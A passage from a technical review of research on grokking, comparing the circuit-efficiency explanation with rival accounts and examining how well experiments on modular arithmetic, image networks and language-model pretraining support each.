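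Prieto and colleagues also found that changing α altered the delay in shallow networks trained with mean-squared error, which generalise anyway. In deeper networks, or with cross-entropy, no value of α produced grokking without regularisation. In their replication of the image experiment from *Omnigrok*, with weights scaled up a hundredfold, softmax collapse affected nearly all the training examples from the beginning. The network generalised further only after weight decay reduced the collapse.

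The lazy-to-rich account is therefore best at explaining why generalisation is late, which the efficiency theory takes as given. *Position* (2025), which argues for studying simplified linear models first, goes further and treats grokking as a special case of poor initialisation. It suggests starting in the rich regime, by shrinking the initial weights or enlarging the targets, instead of waiting to reach it through long training.

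### Two biases, slow drift and random walks

Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023) prove in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* that grokking occurs in several mathematical settings with large initial weights and small weight decay. An early bias leads training to a solution that overfits, and a late bias then quickly corrects it, which produces the sharp rise in test accuracy. In their main results, the late bias comes from weight decay. They add that without weight decay, margin maximisation or a preference for flat regions of the loss can act as the late bias, although the transition may be less sharp.

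*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (Boursier and colleagues, 2025) also treats grokking as norm minimisation on the zero-loss manifold. In their analysis, training first moves quickly to the perfect fit that lazy training would reach, and weight decay then slowly shifts the solution towards smaller norms.

Both results support the efficiency explanation more than they compete with it. They give a rigorous basis for the idea that training first finds a solution that fits the training data but generalises poorly, and then slowly moves towards a better one. Neither the pull towards the early solution nor the later pressure away from it depends on how many examples a memorising circuit must store, so the idea that the balance changes with training set size remains specific to Varma and colleagues.

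Beren Millidge proposed in 2022 that a network that has fit its training data moves randomly among the many weight settings that fit it equally well, until it reaches one that generalises. Training on random batches of examples could cause this motion, but Nanda's and Varma's networks grokked without random batches. Random motion may still matter when training uses small batches, where it could help a network find a general solution that weight decay then preserves. It would then be one possible reason for slow learning, which is compatible with the efficiency explanation.

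### Structured representations

An earlier paper, *Towards Understanding Grokking* (Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, 2022), attributes generalisation to structured representations of the network's inputs. Its simplified theory predicts how fast these representations form and how much data they need.

Ordinary addition shows why data matter. Suppose a network assigns each number a position on a line and computes its answer using only the sum of two positions. Because 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 have the same answer, training favours positions for which the two sums agree, which requires the distance from 1 to 2 to equal the distance from 3 to 4. Each pair of training examples with equal answers adds a similar condition. With enough conditions, only evenly spaced positions remain, and the network gets unseen sums right too.

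The team also mapped how networks behave under different training settings and found four outcomes: comprehension, where the network generalises promptly; grokking, where it generalises late; memorisation, where it fits only the training data; and confusion, where it fails to fit even the training data. Useful representations formed only in the first two cases, within what the team calls a "Goldilocks zone" of settings. In transformers, the settings that led to grokking lay closer to those that led to memorisation.

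This account also has a critical amount of data, but it is the number of examples needed to determine the structure, whereas D_crit in the efficiency theory is the number at which the memorising and generalising circuits need the same norm. Varma and colleagues point out that the simplified theory covers ordinary, not modular, addition in a network with little capacity to do anything else, and that it does not explain semi-grokking. A network that can easily memorise may have enough data to determine the structure and still not use it. The two explanations are compatible if the generalising circuit consists of structured representations and efficiency determines whether training keeps that circuit.

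### Penalties other than the Euclidean norm

Weight decay penalises the Euclidean norm of the parameters, but other penalties rank solutions differently. A circuit with a single weight of 3 and a circuit with nine weights of 1 both have a Euclidean norm of 3. The sums of their absolute values, known as the L1 norm, are 3 and 9, so an L1 penalty favours the first. Efficiency therefore depends on which quantity training keeps small. Notsawo and colleagues (2025) examine this dependence in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, drawing on research about low-rank matrices and sparse solutions, in which most entries are zero. If the rule for a task has a sparse solution, an L1 penalty might favour it over memorising even where the Euclidean norm does not.

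L1 penalties have led to grokking in some settings, but Nanda and colleagues consistently found none with L1 in their transformers. Prieto and colleagues offer a reason. Scaling up a network by 1% adds 0.03 to a weight of 3 but only 0.001 to a weight of 0.1. Weight decay shrinks each weight in proportion to its size, so it can cancel this growth exactly. An L1 penalty reduces both weights by the same amount. If that amount is 0.01, the large weight still grows while the small one shrinks to zero, and the logits can go on rising towards softmax collapse.

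Prieto and colleagues obtained grokking by adding the size of the logits to the loss, with no penalty on the weights or other regularisation. This is harder to explain by efficiency than grokking under an L1 penalty. Two circuits that give the same logits incur the same logit penalty, whatever their weight norms, so the penalty gives no advantage to the more efficient circuit. It can only stop the logits from scaling up, leaving gradient descent to determine which circuit the network learns. This fits both Prieto and colleagues' view of weight decay and Varma and colleagues' suggestion of a second, implicit force.

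Weight decay can also act as a different penalty from the one it appears to be. In the model of Gning and Dohmatob, the faint core feature contributes θ = εuv to the output, where ε is its strength and u and v are the two factors of its weight. The smallest weight decay penalty that allows a given θ is

$$\min_{\varepsilon uv = \theta} \frac{\lambda}{2}(u^2 + v^2) = \frac{\lambda}{\varepsilon}\,|\theta|$$

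which is an L1 penalty on θ. Such penalties have a threshold below which a feature disappears altogether. Here the final value of θ is 1 − λ/(εq), or zero if that is negative, where q is the share of the variation in the labels that noise can't account for.

With 400 examples, 360 noise features and a strength of 0.01, q is about 0.1. Without weight decay, θ ends at 1. With λ = 0.0001 it ends at 0.9, and with λ = 0.001 it ends at 0, so the model never learns the core feature.

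The core feature is less efficient because it needs a larger weight norm. Raising θ to 1 requires u and v to equal 10, which adds 200 to the squared norm, while the noise weights that fit the labels best add only about 9. The efficiency explanation requires the reverse, yet the model groks without weight decay. This happens because 360 noise features can't fit 400 labels exactly, so some training loss remains, and reducing it builds up the core feature. Late generalisation can therefore occur even when the generalising solution is less efficient. The transformers in the grokking experiments differ because they can fit all their training data by memorising, so something else must explain why they later generalise.

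### Attempts to combine the explanations

In August 2026 Leon wrote that nobody had proposed a unified explanation of grokking. He suggested that the existing accounts may describe one process at different levels rather than contradict each other. He cited a survey by Bertolotti and Cazzola (2026), which sorts the accounts into three broad types: movement among solutions that already fit the data, a change from initial to learned features, and internal reorganisation into circuits. The survey found that support for each type varies between tasks and networks. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) notes that the weight norm often changes together with generalisation, although its causal role remains unclear.

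The best-developed link is between weight decay and feature learning. In Boursier and colleagues' framework, the slow drift towards small norms is also the move from the lazy solution to the rich one, so weight decay starts or speeds up the transition that Kumar and colleagues describe. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking: Weight Decay induces Feature Learning* (2026) makes the same connection in its subtitle. On this view, the network generalizes late because its initial weights are large or its features are unsuitable, and weight decay drives the eventual transition.

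Gning and Dohmatob propose a looser unification. They compare the quick fitting of noise and the slow growth of the core feature to the fast and slow stages of a chemical reaction, and suggest that the lazy-to-rich transition may reflect a similar separation of time scales. The slow stage can have several causes, such as weak weight decay or a weak signal. Grokking would then be a common learning curve that different mechanisms could produce in different networks.

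Softmax collapse, which is caused by rounding errors, explains why networks trained with cross-entropy often fail to grok without weight decay, and the slingshots that follow from it explain how some succeed anyway. Grokking without weight decay is therefore a weaker objection to the efficiency theory when the evidence comes from float32 training with Adam. The objection still stands for networks trained with plain gradient descent and mean-squared error, and for those trained with StableMax, because they generalise late without weight decay or slingshots.

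Filan suggested a test in which a network groks without weight decay and then continues training on fewer examples. ⊥Grad would suit this test because it keeps the weight norm almost fixed when the steps are small. If efficiency still matters, the network should lose the rule on a subset well below D_crit, because memorising so few answers gives larger margins at the same norm. If weight decay only prevents the network from getting stuck, there is no such reason to expect this loss.

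## How well the explanations have been tested

Varma and colleagues tested their explanation with four predictions: that a larger training set reduces the efficiency of memorising but not of generalising, that ungrokking sets in sharply near D_crit, that its extent does not depend on weight decay, and that semi-grokking can occur. The experiments largely supported all four, and the team wrote that they knew of no other explanation for which "such surprising advance predictions" had been made and confirmed. These results favour their explanation over its rivals only if the rivals gave less reason to expect them.

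### Scoring the rivals

When the team announced the paper online, a reader asked which of the other explanations could have made the same predictions. The reader's point was that a result supports one theory over another only to the extent that the first makes it more probable. If one theory gives ungrokking a 90% chance and another gives it 10%, observing it multiplies the odds in favour of the first by nine. Shah answered by going through the explanations that his paper had listed, treating the two ungrokking predictions as one:

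| Explanation of grokking | Efficiency and dataset size | Ungrokking | Semi-grokking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representations are hard to learn | Silent | Predicts the opposite | Silent |
| Initial weights are large | Silent | Silent | Silent, or the opposite if nothing else matters much |
| Slingshots | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Random walk, if a network can leave a general solution | Silent | Predicts it even on unchanged data, which is false | Not scored |
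| Random walk, if it cannot | Silent | Predicts the opposite | Predicts the opposite |
| The general solution is simpler (the efficiency theory) | Predicts | Predicts | Predicts |

Most of the entries record no prediction, and Shah did not treat these as failures. He argued that people with limited capacity for computation have to work with partial hypotheses, which make predictions about only a few questions. The reader had assumed that a partial hypothesis should lose credit when it makes no prediction about a closely related phenomenon, unless its supporters are still working out the details. Shah agreed that it is useful to know where a hypothesis makes no prediction, and said he had probably sounded more opposed than he was.

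When an explanation doesn't predict a result either way, whether the result counts against it depends on whether the competing explanations exclude each other. Suppose someone with no theory would have given ungrokking a 10% chance. A theory that makes no prediction about ungrokking leaves that figure unchanged, so if only one of the two theories can be true, the result still favours efficiency by nine to one. But slingshots and efficiency can both be real, in different kinds of training run, and then evidence for one is not evidence against the other. In that case, ungrokking counts against slingshots only as a general explanation of grokking.

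Shah is also one of the favoured theory's two lead authors, and the table covers only that theory's predictions. The efficiency theory often makes no prediction where its rivals do. For example, it gives no reason why a larger ε in Adam should prevent grokking, or why replacing the softmax should allow grokking without weight decay. The list also leaves out softmax collapse and the move from lazy to rich training, which are now among the strongest alternatives.

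Some of the entries seem too harsh. Shah reasoned that a grokked network has already learned its representation, so the difficulty of learning one gives no reason to expect the network to lose it. But in the account of Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, the training examples determine the structure of the representation only if there are enough of them. With fewer examples, other structures can also reach low training loss, and weight decay could pull the network towards one of them. "Silent" would be a fairer entry than "predicts the opposite".

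The two cases for the random walk also leave out the possibility that a network wanders among all the weight settings that fit its data. It should then spend most of its time where most of those settings are. Suppose that 99.9% of the settings that fit 30% of the addition table also generalise, but only 1% of those that fit 3% of the table do. A grokked network would then keep the rule almost all the time on the larger training set and lose it on the smaller one. This version predicts ungrokking, including a threshold. Its weakness is that Varma and colleagues trained without random batches, so nothing obvious would have made their networks wander.

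The entry for efficiency on semi-grokking gives the theory too much credit. The theory allows semi-grokking but does not require it, so failing to find it would not have refuted the theory. Finding it still supports the theory if semi-grokking was more likely under this theory than under its rivals, but ungrokking is better evidence because it was the riskier prediction.

### What single runs can show

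Even a risky prediction is only as good as the experiment that tests it. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* examines how easily a few runs can mislead. The study trained a transformer with 11,856 parameters, small enough for hundreds of repeats, and counted a run as successful if its test accuracy reached 70% at any point. Three apparent effects in its early runs did not hold up:

| Early impression | Follow-up | Result |
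|---|---|---|
| Changing the number of processor threads moves the success rate from 95% to 55% | 300 seeds with one thread and with four | 74 and 81 successes; 49 seeds changed outcome |
| Training on a graphics processor (GPU) cuts the success rate from 95% to 45% | 100 seeds on each device | 86 successes on the ordinary processor, 85 on the GPU; 19 seeds changed outcome |
| The formula a·b + c·d modulo 10 is beyond the network (0 of 10 runs) | Stronger weight decay, or more training data | The network can learn it |

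The number of threads affects only the order in which the processor adds numbers. Computers round after each addition, so the order can slightly change the result. In double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Such differences can grow over thousands of training steps. Changing from one thread to four lowered one seed's test accuracy from 80% to zero and raised another's from 25% to 100%. Overall, 21 seeds succeeded only with one thread and 28 only with four. That difference could easily be due to chance, so rounding had no detectable effect on how many seeds succeeded.

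An experimenter who changes one setting and compares one run with another could therefore see a difference about one time in six even if the setting has no effect. That figure comes from one very small network and may be lower for larger ones. The network also shows little of the usual delay, because its training accuracy is never far ahead of its test accuracy, so the study is better evidence about whether a network generalises than about how late it does.

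A single run, even one the researchers picked by hand, is enough to show that semi-grokking can happen, but not how often or why. The ungrokking results are better supported, since they include ten seeds at each of seven subset sizes, and test accuracy drops at about the same subset size across several strengths of weight decay. Varma and colleagues measured the two circuits' logits during training in one run, so the order of events in it may not be typical.

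Repeating runs does not fix an unfair comparison. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* at first found that transformers took 2.18 times as long to grok as simpler networks without attention. Correcting the transformer's weight decay and learning rate reduced the ratio to 1.11. The two designs still used different optimisers, learning rates and strengths of weight decay, although the study calls the final settings matched. With five runs of each, the remaining difference of 5,200 steps is about half its standard error, so it is no evidence that either design groks more slowly.

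The study's averages also leave out runs that did not grok. For two-layer networks, the reported mean delay of 72,000 steps is based on four of five runs. The fifth had not grokked after 400,000 steps, and including it would raise the mean to at least 137,000.

### The wall that stronger weight decay removed

The failure on a·b + c·d seems to conflict with the efficiency theory. The ten failed runs trained on about 8% of the task's 10,000 possible inputs, with a weight decay of 0.01. According to *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, the network can learn the formula with higher weight decay. If 800 examples are too few at one weight decay and enough at another, the critical dataset size appears to depend on weight decay, which Varma and colleagues say it should not.

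But their prediction is about where training finally settles, and these runs probably stopped too early to get there. With 800 examples in batches of 16, the maximum of 1,500 epochs is 75,000 steps. At the study's learning rate of 0.003, a weight decay of 0.01 shrinks the weights by 0.003% per step. In the networks behind the norm-separation delay law, the squared norm fell by a factor of 7.5 to 28.5 between memorising and generalising. If the same holds here, weight decay alone would need 34,000 to 56,000 steps to shrink the weights that far, roughly half to three quarters of the run. At a weight decay of 0.1, it would need 3,400 to 5,600 steps.

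A later study of the same model design, Ootani's *Small Enough to Know Everything* (2026), supports the same conclusion. It trained networks of the same size on addition modulo 10 for up to 15,000 epochs. At a weight decay of 0.01, 10 of 12 runs (83%) succeeded, compared with 27% in the earlier study. The comparison is imperfect because the later networks started from random weights, while the earlier ones had first trained on ordinary text. Still, the result shows that a network this small can generalise with low weight decay.

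The wall therefore looks like a limit on training time, and it neither contradicts nor confirms a threshold that is independent of weight decay. With 160 training examples, all ten runs failed at weight decays of both 0.01 and 0.1, which could mean that memorising is more efficient there or that even the stronger setting needed more time. An ungrokking experiment would distinguish the two explanations. The researcher would train the network on all 10,000 inputs, then cut the training set to 800 with weight decay at 0.01 and continue until accuracy settled. If the network kept the rule, 800 examples would be above the threshold, and the original runs would have been too short.

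### Criteria fixed in advance

Ootani used 360 runs with models of 12,000, 1 million and 50 million parameters to test whether regularities found in the smallest model hold in larger ones. The study classed each regularity as conserved, deformed or broken. Ootani preregistered it, recording the hypotheses and the rules for judging them beforehand to avoid choosing criteria after seeing the results. Each task had only 100 possible inputs, so Ootani could check every one and calculate the best accuracy that any method could achieve from the training examples.

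None of the 144 runs significantly exceeded the best test accuracy its training data allowed, which Ootani counts as a conserved law. If the training set leaves out every sum that begins with a certain digit, for example, a network cannot infer what that digit means in first position. Leaving out one, two or three digits lowered the limit to 71%, 43% and 14% respectively. This result is more a check on the measurements than a discovery about training, because no method can reliably beat such a limit. A run also had to reach 70% to count as successful, so networks with a limit of 43% or 14% were almost certain to fail.

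The result on conflicting codes was more informative. Ootani gave the two inputs different codes, so that one symbol could mean 3 in first position and 7 in second, and measured conflict as the number of swaps needed to turn one code into the other. At every model size, more conflict meant later generalisation, with correlations between 0.75 and 0.85, above the required 0.5. Larger models did worse. With codes four swaps apart, 7 of 12 runs succeeded at 12,000 parameters, 2 at 1 million and none at 50 million. Lower learning rates and training three times as long produced at most one success in twelve for the largest model.

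The new runs did not reproduce the third regularity. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* found that the success rate first rises and then falls as weight decay increases. In the new runs, every network succeeded at both 0.1 and 0.3, and Ootani concluded that the fall had been a feature of the earlier set-up. However, the earlier study's published rates fall at a weight decay of 1.0, which the new runs did not include, so the fall may still occur in the new set-up. At 0.01, successes dropped from 10 of 12 in the smallest model to 1 of 12 in the largest. Ootani suspects that most of these failed runs were unfinished.

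Ootani's study uses survival analysis, as in medical research, to study the time to grokking, so a run that has not yet grokked is treated as unfinished rather than dropped or recorded as incapable of grokking. The same caution applies to many earlier negative results, including Nanda and colleagues' finding that their networks did not grok without regularisation.

Ootani also shows that the highest accuracy in a run is an unreliable measure. Using it instead of the final accuracy produced four false violations of the limit, because each run had about 150 evaluations on a test set of only 30 inputs. If a network gets each of 30 answers right with a probability of 14%, it has about a 2% chance of scoring 30% or more in one evaluation. Over 150 independent evaluations, the chance of at least one such score is about 94%, though the real figure is lower because successive evaluations of one network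 are not independent. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* used the highest accuracy as its criterion, and its weight decay experiment had only 20 test pairs, so some of its successes may have been brief peaks.

Preregistration can also stop a faulty experiment from passing as a negative result. Opus and Lu set out to test whether independently trained networks become more or less alike when they grok. The order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary, so they first had to match the neurons of each pair of networks. Their code rearranged the weights but not the biases, the constants that each layer adds, so it changed what the networks computed. Their check missed the error because it used the same code to scramble and restore a network. Because checks on the measurement method failed, the rules they had registered classed the outcome as "undetermined". They later found that one of their main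 statistical tests could not have detected the differences they simulated, so its result of no change was also uninformative.

Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, registered their predictions before studying how a small language model learns a rule about pronouns and then stops applying it, even though no data was removed. Their predictions about deliberately destroying the rule were correct. One prediction about the model's internal preferences failed because of a single run, and another about larger public models missed its target by 0.008. In one experiment the rule disappeared as predicted, but the change to the data also damaged unrelated abilities, so the result did not count under their own criteria.

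Li and Sreedhar's finding complicates one entry in Shah's table. Shah rejected a version of the random walk explanation because his team's networks never lost the rule on unchanged data, but this language model did lose it. However, the loss began at steps 2,800 and 2,900 in the two runs where Li and Sreedhar could date it reliably, and random wandering would be unlikely to produce such similar times. They attribute the loss to competition from a more common pattern in the text.

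### Measurements at the moment of grokking

A network can keep changing long after it generalises. In *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, Truong (2026) tracked the effective rank of the embeddings, roughly the number of independent directions they use, in simple networks trained on addition and multiplication modulo 59. In the addition networks that grokked fastest, the rank was about 50 when test accuracy reached 90% and about 7 after much longer training. Across the networks that fully generalised, the rank at grokking was typically three to five times its final value. It took at least 10,000 more steps to fall, about as long as grokking itself. In a transformer, the rank at grokking was only 1.3 to 1.5 times its final value.

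An early measurement can also hide differences between networks. Truong trained networks with the weight norm held at several fixed levels. At the two lowest levels, the effective ranks at grokking were 46 and 48, which would suggest equally complex solutions. With further training, the first rank fell to 42 and the second to 12.

How long the compression takes depends on the network's design. In one comparison, a transformer had completed 87% of its compression by the time it grokked. Adding layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers passing between layers, reduced this to 25%. Truong suspected that the rescaling was responsible and registered a test with a simpler form of rescaling. The figure for that network was 90%, so Truong rejected the explanation.

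Truong does not say that any published study drew a false conclusion from an early measurement, and much of the evidence on grokking avoids this problem. Nanda and colleagues followed their progress measures throughout training, and Mehendale and Chopra tracked the rank of their networks past the transition and found that it fell most steeply after test accuracy had risen. Quantities that researchers recorded only at the transition are more doubtful. For instance, the weight norms at grokking in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* describe a network that may still contain much of its memorised solution. They are useful for studying when grokking happens, but they cannot show how much norm the generalising circuit needs by itself.

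A network can still change after long training. In some of Truong's runs with low weight decay, the effective rank stayed near 22 for a while after grokking, then fell to about 4 while the weight norm roughly doubled. The efficiency theory does not obviously predict this rise in the norm. In one run from Varma and colleagues' search for semi-grokking, test accuracy stayed near 55% for 10 million epochs and then rose to 100%. Because D_crit is defined by where training ends up, estimating it requires telling such a plateau apart from the final state.

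## Grokking in image models and language models

Almost all the experiments so far used small networks and tasks with an exact rule. Filan told Varma that, as far as he knew, nobody had observed grokking in training runs that people care about. Varma and colleagues expect circuits, efficiency and speed of learning to matter in realistic tasks too, but they do not expect a single sharp switch.

### Why a realistic task should not switch all at once

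The circuit-efficiency explanation of the sharp rise in test accuracy on modular addition requires two clusters of circuits with none in between. But language modelling draws on spelling, grammar, arithmetic and much else. Many families of circuits contribute, and they probably differ widely in efficiency and in how fast the network learns them.

If 100 circuits each handle 1% of the test inputs, and one of them replaces a memorised shortcut every 1,000 steps, overall test accuracy rises by one percentage point per 1,000 steps. This looks like a straight line, even though each replacement may be sudden on its own inputs. Varma and colleagues note a similar structure in Michaud and colleagues (2023), who propose that performance improves smoothly with model size because larger models learn more of a long list of separate algorithms.

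Efficiency is also harder to define for such tasks. Comparing norms works for modular addition because both circuits fit the training data perfectly. If one circuit gets 60% of the training examples right with a norm of 5 and another gets 80% right with a norm of 9, it is unclear which is more efficient.

Model size alone does not seem to prevent grokking. In Ootani's experiments on addition modulo 10, with the same code for both inputs, networks of 12,000, 1 million and 50 million parameters took a median of 700, 900 and 2,300 epochs to reach 70% test accuracy. All the networks generalised, though the larger ones took longer. The task was tiny, however, so the results provide little evidence about tasks without an exact rule.

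### Image networks that become robust late

*Omnigrok* produced grokking in image recognition by starting networks with unusually large weights. In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) looked for grokking in networks with ordinary starting weights. Test accuracy showed no sign of a delay in these networks, so they measured accuracy on adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to make the network answer wrongly.

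They attacked the test images throughout training with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly shifts each pixel in the direction that raises the network's loss while keeping it within ε of its original value. They used six values of ε, from 0.03 to 0.20. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, 0.03 is about 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

A ResNet18, a standard image network with 18 layers, began to resist these attacks on CIFAR-10 only after about 10,000 training steps. By 200,000 steps it was almost as accurate on attacked images as on ordinary ones. Humayun and colleagues call this delayed robustness. They also found it in networks trained on handwritten digits, CIFAR-100 and a small subset of ImageNet, and in a 12-layer transformer that predicted the next character in Shakespeare's works. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*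 (2026) illustrates the same pattern in another network trained on digits.

Robustness appeared after these networks had fitted their training data, and usually after they had reached their final test accuracy. This delay resembles grokking, but the improvement was slow, taking most of the 200,000 steps on CIFAR-10.

Robustness can appear to rise when it hasn't, because gradient-based attacks may fail on a very confident network, whose gradients are close to zero. Humayun and colleagues therefore also used Auto-Attack, a collection of different attacks. Robustness to Auto-Attack also rose in a run where generalisation was late, so the gain in that run is probably real.

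Their explanation concerns the shape of the function the network computes. A network of ReLU neurons divides the space of possible images into regions and computes a linear function within each one. Humayun and colleagues estimate how many region boundaries lie near an image by placing 50 points close around it and counting the neurons that are active at some of these points and inactive at others. They call the result local complexity.

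Local complexity typically fell at first, rose while the network fitted its training data, and then fell again. During the second fall, the boundaries moved away from the images and gathered where the network switches from one answer to another. In one network trained on digits, two patches of input space near such a switch contained about 88,000 and 123,000 regions, while two patches of the same size further away contained about 33,000 each. The second fall always began before the late rise in robustness.

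A simple calculation shows why a large linear region around an image could help. Let g be the gap between the right logit and a wrong one, and let a_i be the rate at which that gap changes with pixel i. If the network is linear over the whole range of the attack, the worst attack changes the gap by ε times the sum of the |a_i|, so it fails when

$$\frac{g(x)}{\sum_i |a_i|} > \varepsilon$$

If the gap is 8 and the slopes add up to 200, the ratio is 0.04, so an attack of 0.06 changes the network's prediction but an attack of 0.03 doesn't. Multiplying every logit by ten raises the gap to 80 and the sum of the slopes to 2,000, which leaves the ratio unchanged. A network therefore can't become more robust just by scaling up its logits. The gap has to grow relative to the slopes.

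Efficiency is also a ratio that involves logits, but it compares them with the parameter norm instead of the slopes. Humayun and colleagues did not measure efficiency, and they used weight decay only for the digit networks. The efficiency theory suggests that stronger weight decay should speed up the change, but raising weight decay from 0 to 1 delayed robustness on digits. They also report that weight decay can make the second fall happen earlier, depending on its strength. These results are weak evidence against the theory, because it compares a circuit that generalises with one that doesn't, and these networks generalised both before and after they became robust.

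When the team trained digit networks on random labels, using more examples delayed the second fall in local complexity, whereas with true labels it made the fall happen earlier. This resembles the contrast Varma and colleagues measured between memorising and generalising circuits, but theirs was in norm rather than training time.

The "always" in the title of Humayun and colleagues' paper is too strong. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales the signals within a network using averages over each batch, removed or greatly delayed the effect on CIFAR-10, and they write that nearly all modern high-performing networks use it. They also say they don't know why the boundaries move so late in training.

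### Chaining facts

Some reasoning tasks lie between modular addition and ordinary text. For example, a network that has stored who Anna's mother is and where that woman works could combine the two facts to say where Anna's mother works. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (Li, Fan and Zhou, 2025) describes experiments by Wang and colleagues (2024), who trained small transformers from scratch on synthetic tasks that require reasoning without written intermediate steps. The networks generalised only after a long period of overfitting.

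The efficiency argument extends to this kind of task. If 1,000 people and places are each linked to others by 10 facts, there are 10,000 single facts but up to 100,000 chains of two. A network that memorises the conclusion of each chain needs more norm for every chain in its training set, whereas one that combines facts needs only the facts and a mechanism for chaining them. With enough chains in the training data, weight decay should favour combining facts. But this argument rests on counting facts, and testing it would require comparing the norms of the two solutions at equal logits. These tasks also resemble modular addition more than ordinary text, because their facts are consistent and every answer follows from a rule.

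### Delayed generalisation during pretraining

During pretraining, language models learn to predict the next token in a very large collection of text, typically training on each passage only about once. Each new batch is therefore almost a test set, so there is little of the usual gap between training and test accuracy. The efficiency theory gives a second reason to doubt that a long memorising phase would occur. A common grammatical pattern appears in so many sentences that storing them one by one should take far more norm than learning the pattern. Memorising could still take less norm for something that appears only a few times.

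Li and colleagues looked for grokking in OLMoE, an openly available language model with 7 billion parameters. They studied ten checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at even intervals during pretraining. They used 10,000 passages from the training data and 10,000 test questions for each of four areas: mathematics, code, common-sense questions and specialised knowledge. They counted a passage as memorised from the step after which its loss stayed low and close to its final value. Before testing each checkpoint, they briefly trained it to follow instructions.

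Li and colleagues did not find grokking in the model as a whole. The model memorised different passages at different times, and benchmark scores began to improve steadily only after it had memorised enough of them. Mathematics and code required many more memorised passages than the other two areas. The researchers then sorted the passages by when the model had memorised them, sorted the test questions by when its answers became consistently right, and matched groups with similar content. In the four matched groups they show for mathematics, test accuracy rose sharply some time after the training loss had levelled off, which they call local grokking.

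The sorting alone could produce such a leap. Suppose a question belongs to the checkpoint 7 group if the model answers it correctly at checkpoint 7 and every later checkpoint, but not at checkpoint 6. Accuracy for that group must then be 0% at checkpoint 6 and 100% from checkpoint 7 onwards, even if accuracy over all questions rises in a straight line. Li and colleagues also focused on questions the model eventually answered consistently, and on passages it had memorised early, which leaves more time for a delay to appear.

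A language model's loss on a passage can level off before the model has trained on it, as Li and colleagues point out. They attribute this to the model combining what it has learned elsewhere, and acknowledge that earlier work might call it generalisation. A low loss is therefore weaker evidence here than in modular addition that the model fitted its training data before it generalised.

Li and colleagues' internal measurements do not depend on how they sorted the questions. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer sends each token to a few of its many small subnetworks. After the loss on a passage had settled, the passage's route through these subnetworks became more similar to the routes of other passages and more consistent from layer to layer. Both measures correlated strongly with benchmark results. They conclude that the model keeps finding shared ways to encode what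 it has memorised. This resembles a move towards more efficient circuits, but they based their conclusion on routes and did not compare parameter norms.

### A closer look at grammar

In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) object that the instruction training in Li and colleagues' study makes it unclear whether pretraining alone caused the changes, and that the study has no separate validation set. They tried to build such a set for grammar.

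Their test consists of sentence pairs such as "Paula references Robert" and "Paula reference Robert". The model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. From each pair they extracted the words that determine which sentence is grammatical, here "Paula references" and "Paula reference". A pair counted as exposed if either phrase appeared word for word in the training text, and as unexposed otherwise. They trained models of 35, 60 and 130 million parameters for 2,000 steps and tested them every 100 steps.

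The main results come from three runs of the middle-sized model. On five grammatical patterns, accuracy reached 80% on exposed pairs 100 to 900 steps before it did on unexposed pairs. To test whether group size alone could explain these lags, Muckatira and colleagues split the pairs 1,000 times into random groups of the same sizes, which rarely produced lags as long. A sixth pattern showed no lag in any run, and they left it out of the main analysis. They had also selected patterns that the model learned neither too early nor too late to observe.

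This is a real lag, but it differs from grokking in two ways. The model had not fitted its training data first, since the training loss was still falling, from 7.59 at step 100 to 4.00 at step 2,000. And the improvement was mostly gradual. In one run, accuracy on the unexposed pairs first reached different levels at these steps:

| Grammatical pattern | 70% | 80% | 85% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
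| Determiner and noun ("this sketch") | 500 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,400 |
| Subject and verb, with the verb changed | 600 | 600 | 700 | 1,300 |
| Subject and verb, with the subject changed | 700 | 800 | 1,200 | Not reached |
| Irregular past forms ("went", "gone") | 500 | 800 | 1,400 | Not reached |
| Sentences beginning with "there" | 800 | 1,400 | Not reached | Not reached |

Only subject–verb agreement with a changed verb went from 70% to 85% within about 100 steps. The others took at least 500.

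Word frequency may also explain the lag more simply than a move from memorising to generalising. Phrases that appear word for word in the training text probably contain more common words, and a model learns the grammar of common words sooner. The random groups controlled for size but not for word frequency. A pair also counted as exposed if its phrase appeared anywhere in the 2,000 steps, even if the model had answered it correctly before the phrase appeared. Muckatira and colleagues cite a finding that word frequency has little effect on grammar in fully trained models, but it could matter more in the first 2,000 steps.

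The closest the researchers came to measuring efficiency was tracking code length, the number of bits needed to encode a phrase using the model's probabilities. A phrase takes 10 bits if the model gives it a probability of 1 in 1,024, and 5 bits if the probability is 1 in 32. For most patterns, the code length of unexposed grammatical phrases fell mainly between the steps at which the exposed and the unexposed pairs reached 80%. This shows that the model came to predict the phrases better, but not how much parameter norm that took.

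On most patterns, the smallest model reached 80% accuracy on unexposed pairs before the largest one did. Muckatira and colleagues suggest that limited capacity forces a small model to find general patterns earlier. That would fit the idea that memorising takes a lot of capacity. But the largest model was trained at half the learning rate of the smallest, which could explain the difference on its own.

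### How a threshold can create a jump

Some measures turn steady improvement into an apparent leap. Schaeffer and colleagues made this objection in 2023 to claims that language models suddenly acquire new abilities, and Muckatira and colleagues take it up for their own results. Suppose that an answer consists of ten tokens and counts as right only if all ten are right, with each token equally likely to be right and independent of the others:

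| Chance that one token is right | Loss per token | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 0.36 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 0.22 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 34.9% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 59.9% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 90.4% |

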